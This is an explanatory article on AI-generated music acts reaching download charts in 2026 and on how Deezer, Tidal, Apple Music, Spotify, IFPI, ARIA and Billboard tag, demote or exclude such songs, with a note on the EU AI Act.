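AI acts continued to get their best chart positions from downloads. On April 1, The Washington Times (2026) reported that "Another Day Old", credited to the blues singer Eddie Dalton, had been No. 1 on iTunes for nearly a week. Dallas Little, a producer in South Carolina, had created the act. Dalton's videos showed an older man, and his sound drew comparisons with Otis Redding.

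At one point Dalton had 11 songs in the iTunes top 100, with fewer than 7,000 sales, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Singer “Eddie Dalton” Has 11 Singles On iTunes Top 100*. If that total covers all 11 songs, they averaged under 640 sales each. At $1.29 a song, buying every copy would have cost about $9,000.

"Another Day Old" was No. 2 on the Official Singles Sales Chart, which leaves out streams, but British newspapers reported that it was No. 2 on the main UK singles chart. Complete Music Update pointed out that the song was missing from the main Top 100 and from Spotify's daily list of the 200 most played songs in Britain. It had 1.73 million Spotify plays worldwide, while the No. 2 song on the main chart that week, by Bella Kay, had 4.1 million in the UK alone.

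Complete Music Update thought somebody might have bought downloads to raise the song's chart position, but offered no purchase records. It noted that such a scheme would lose money on the downloads themselves, because the store keeps part of the price. The purchases would be a marketing expense, which newspaper coverage might make worthwhile.

Little denied that he was misleading people. He said that every social media video carried a clear notice of AI use and that many listeners knew and enjoyed the music anyway. Spotify credited him as composer and producer, but listeners couldn't tell from those credits alone that the singer was artificial. As with Solomon Ray, people who found the act on social media could learn more than those who heard a song in a playlist.

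Gadget Review's *Another Fake AI Performer Just Reached No. 1 on iTunes* reported that IngaRose, an AI R&B act, also topped iTunes, with "Celebrate Me". Her Instagram profile advertised "human written lyrics", which may be true but leaves out who is singing. Arthur Hayes's gospel No. 1 followed in July, so Solomon Ray's success on iTunes was not a one-off.

### Streaming services: declarations and detectors

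Deezer tags songs that its detector identifies as AI-generated and stops recommending them. It also withholds royalties for plays it considers fraudulent. Deezer tagged Sienna Rose's albums as AI-generated. It has published no result for Solomon Ray, but its detector is designed to recognise Suno's output, so Deezer would probably tag his songs too.

Two smaller services adopted similar rules. Qobuz announced in February that it would tag AI-generated songs and remove those that impersonated artists or manipulated streaming. In June, Tidal went further and decided to pay no royalties for wholly AI-generated songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*.

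Tidal counts a song as AI-generated if generative AI made every component. Townsend could argue that "Find Your Rest" is exempt because he wrote the lyrics. But Tidal told 404 Media (*Tidal says it won't pay royalties for AI-generated music*) that it would use detection tools to identify AI-generated songs from July 15, and a detector that analyses sound can't tell who wrote the words. Both acts would therefore probably lose their Tidal royalties.

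Apple Music relies on record companies and distributors to declare AI use. In March, it introduced tags for four parts of a release: the recording, composition, artwork and music video. A tag applies when AI made a "material portion" of that part, according to Far Out's *Apple Music introduces AI “transparency” tags for AI music*. MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting* reported that companies could use the tags immediately and would have to use them for future deliveries.

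Under Apple's tagging system, Townsend's distributor would need to tag the recording and artwork of a new Solomon Ray release, and perhaps the composition, since ChatGPT helped with the lyrics. Sienna Rose's distributor might not know how her owner made the songs. Because the system relies on declarations, it works best with creators who are willing to be truthful. The tags also didn't remove AI acts from Apple's sales charts, where Dalton still reached No. 1.

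### Spotify's AI Persona badge

Spotify kept its January position for several months, while giving artists more ways to identify themselves. In April it began testing credits that show how a musician used AI, if the musician chooses to disclose it. That month it also introduced a verification badge for artists with a steady audience and signs of a real career, such as concert dates and merchandise. AI acts were not eligible, according to That Eric Alper's *Spotify Launches Verified by Spotify Badge to Help Listeners Identify Real Artists*. A new human singer might not qualify either, so the lack of a badge is weak evidence that an artist is artificial.

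On August 11, Spotify announced the AI Persona badge, a label for AI artists. Fu (2026) reported in *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge* that the company would review profiles that appeared to show photorealistic AI-generated identities. Creators could also declare their own profiles from that day. The badges would start appearing in mid-September on profiles, in search results and beside songs in playlists. If Spotify applied the badge itself, it would notify the artist, who could appeal.

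Spotify also decided not to recommend these acts' music. Listeners would normally hear it only if they searched for the act or followed it, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). This was a major change, because Spotify had said in January that it would not penalise AI songs. Spotify could reply that it was penalising invented identities and not the use of AI, but the result for acts like these two is much the same.

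Both acts fit the description of an AI Persona. Townsend could declare Solomon Ray as one. If Sienna Rose's owner did not declare her, Spotify could still apply the badge after examining her pictures. If the owner appealed, they would have to persuade Spotify that she was real.

Losing recommendations would matter much more to Sienna Rose than to Solomon Ray, whose No. 1s came from paid downloads, which Spotify doesn't control. Some of Rose's listeners found her when Spotify played her after Olivia Dean, and an early badge might have kept her from becoming famous. But Spotify starts its reviews with profiles above certain audience thresholds, according to PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid-September*, so a new act could still attract many listeners before a review.

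The badge concerns the artist's identity, so a human singer who hides behind an AI-generated face could receive one even if she recorded every note herself. A real musician who releases songs under his own name would not receive one, even if the voice is AI.

### Josh Fawaz and the new chart rules

Australian DJ Josh Fawaz's cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" received heavy radio play and topped the Australian dance singles chart, though reports disagree on how high it reached on other charts. According to Schmahl, writing for the music technology site Gearnews, Fawaz listed AI vocals and drums in the song's Spotify credits only after a backlash from the music industry, when it already had more than 48 million plays. Until then, the public knew who had released the song but could not tell from the credits that the singer was artificial.

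By then, the record industry was preparing common rules. On July 10, IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, and several other groups announced two voluntary tags. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) describes them as follows:

- "AI-Generated" means that AI produced all or the main part of the recording's creative elements. An AI lead vocal or key instrumental performance is enough.
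- "AI-Assisted" means that humans performed the lead vocal and main instruments, but AI supplied some of the expression.

The tags do not cover lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art. Solomon Ray's songs would therefore be tagged "AI-Generated" no matter how much of the lyrics Townsend wrote, and Sienna Rose's would be too if her vocals were made with a generator.

On July 29, eleven companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed that charts admit songs made with AI only if they were "substantially human made". The principles, which IFPI adopted the next day, also require a lawful and authorised AI service, honest streaming figures and a notice to listeners, among other conditions. A chart should exclude a song when there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of these conditions, according to IFPI (2026).

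IFPI applied the principles to the charts it manages in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It was working with national groups to extend them to 24 more countries, including Sweden, France and Australia. Neither list included the United States or Britain.

Australia's rules took effect with the chart dated August 31. ARIA (2026), the association that runs the charts, excluded wholly AI-generated songs. It adopted IFPI's broader definition, under which a song with an AI lead vocal counts as wholly AI-generated. If the vocals Fawaz credited to AI include the lead, his song would be excluded. ARIA can remove songs from past charts and ask for its No. 1 awards back, though artists may contest an exclusion with evidence. It judges albums one track at a time, according to TechRepublic's *ARIA Bans Fully AI-Generated Songs From Australian Music Charts*.

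Billboard did not exclude a song just because AI had made it. Solomon Ray had four No. 1s on its gospel download chart by late March 2026. Billboard uses Deezer's detector to identify AI songs, and in August it was testing detection with Luminate, its data supplier. Luminate can now flag AI-generated songs and planned to show the flags to its customers later in 2026, according to RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026).

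Billboard could withhold a song over a legal dispute, as it did in November 2025 with "I Run", the Haven song accused of copying Jorja Smith's voice, according to a statement quoted by DJROBBLOG. The Music reported that the UK's Official Charts Company suspended the same song after rights holders sent takedown notices to streaming services. Eddie Dalton, an artificial singer, appeared on a British sales chart months later, so having an artificial singer was not enough by itself to exclude a song there.

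The table applies these rules to the two acts as if they had been in force when the acts appeared.

| Service or chart | Main trigger | Result | Solomon Ray | Sienna Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Suspicion of substantial AI use | Removal | Removed | Probably removed |
| Deezer | Detector | AI tag, no recommendations | Probably tagged | Tagged |
| Tidal | Detector | AI tag, no royalties | Probably both | Probably both |
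| Apple Music | Declaration | AI tag | Tagged if declared | Tagged if declared |
| Spotify | Declaration or profile review | Badge, few recommendations | Badge | Badge after a review |
| Charts using IFPI's principles | Reason to believe a song breaks the rules | Exclusion | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| Billboard | Legal dispute | May withhold the song | Still eligible | Still eligible |
| UK Official Charts | Suspected infringement | Suspension | Still eligible | Still eligible |

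### What the law adds

The industry's tags are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read. This requirement was originally due to start on August 2, 2026, though the European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market more time. Such a mark would help a streaming service identify a song as AI-generated, but it would not by itself notify listeners.

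The Act also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. It defines a deepfake as something that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appears authentic. Solomon Ray and Sienna Rose are invented people, so this duty may not apply unless their voices or pictures resemble a real person's. In Britain, the record industry's trade body urged the government in May to act on AI tags, according to Novara Media's *AI-Generated Songs Banned From Music Charts in Australia*.

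### Tags, exclusions and separate charts

The case for tagging AI songs is simpler. Most people in Deezer's 2025 survey wanted tags, and one would have answered Sienna Rose's fans when they asked whether she was AI-generated. The music lawyer Chris Castle argues that consistent information from distributors would also improve credits and royalty payments and reduce fraud. Houghton (2026), in *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*, adds that chart compilers would no longer have to identify AI songs after they had gone viral.

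One argument for excluding AI songs from charts is that, as IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, says, charts "celebrate human artistry and endeavour" as well as tracking sales. On that view, Solomon Ray's No. 1 took recognition from a human gospel singer, even if every buyer knew Ray was AI-generated. But charts also show what people are listening to. Sweden's official chart left out the song at the top of Spotify's national ranking, so it showed Swedish listening less accurately that week.

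A separate AI chart would give human singers their own ranking and still let the public see how many people bought or played an AI song. This would be especially useful for small download charts. Alternatively, Billboard could tag the AI songs on its existing chart and publish a second version without them. Either way, someone would have to decide which songs belong on which list.

Deciding whether a song counts as human-made is hardest when people and software share the work. In Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), Steve Canfield argues that nobody can check whether a song is "substantially human made", because the sound of a chord progression or verse doesn't show who or what wrote it. He points out that Jacub's team defended the human creative process behind the song, not the vocal.

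His objection is strong for a human recording of a song that AI wrote. It matters less for Jacub or Solomon Ray, because under the July definitions an AI lead vocal is enough to make a recording count as AI. ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN, which register songs, reject works made entirely by AI but accept partly human ones. Townsend's lyrics could therefore help him register "Find Your Rest" as a composition, even though the recording could not enter an IFPI chart.

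ARIA allows a human lead singer to use AI backing vocals, but Deezer's detector can't reliably tell which part of a song the AI made, so an eligible singer might have to prove that she sang the lead. Musicians have a chance to do this through ARIA's disputes process and Spotify's appeals, and it would be wise to keep their original vocal recordings. Bandcamp's power to act on suspicion is a greater risk to musicians whose work merely sounds artificial.

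The requirement to use authorised software is also hard to enforce. Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) notes that musicians would have to list every AI tool they used, and that the industry would need a clearer guide to which ones are licensed. Suno, for example, has a licensing deal with Warner, but Universal and Sony were still suing it in July.

Those companies have a financial interest in the rule, since it gives musicians a reason to use services that pay record companies. The rule can still be justified, because the singers whose recordings trained the software have a reasonable claim to payment, and charts have no obligation to promote a product that may have used their work unlawfully. But whether software is licensed doesn't show how much human creativity went into a song. A fully licensed generator could still produce an act with no human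 singer, and a human singer could use an unlicensed tool for a few backing vocals.

Creators such as Townsend and Jacub's team object that the rules undervalue their work. Townsend chose and revised repeatedly, which is certainly more than pressing a button. A producer who hires a singer may do similar work and still receive a chart position, but the producer's record has a human performance at its centre. A chart can reasonably reserve places for such performances without denying that Townsend made creative choices. A tag could name him as the creator and identify the voice as AI.
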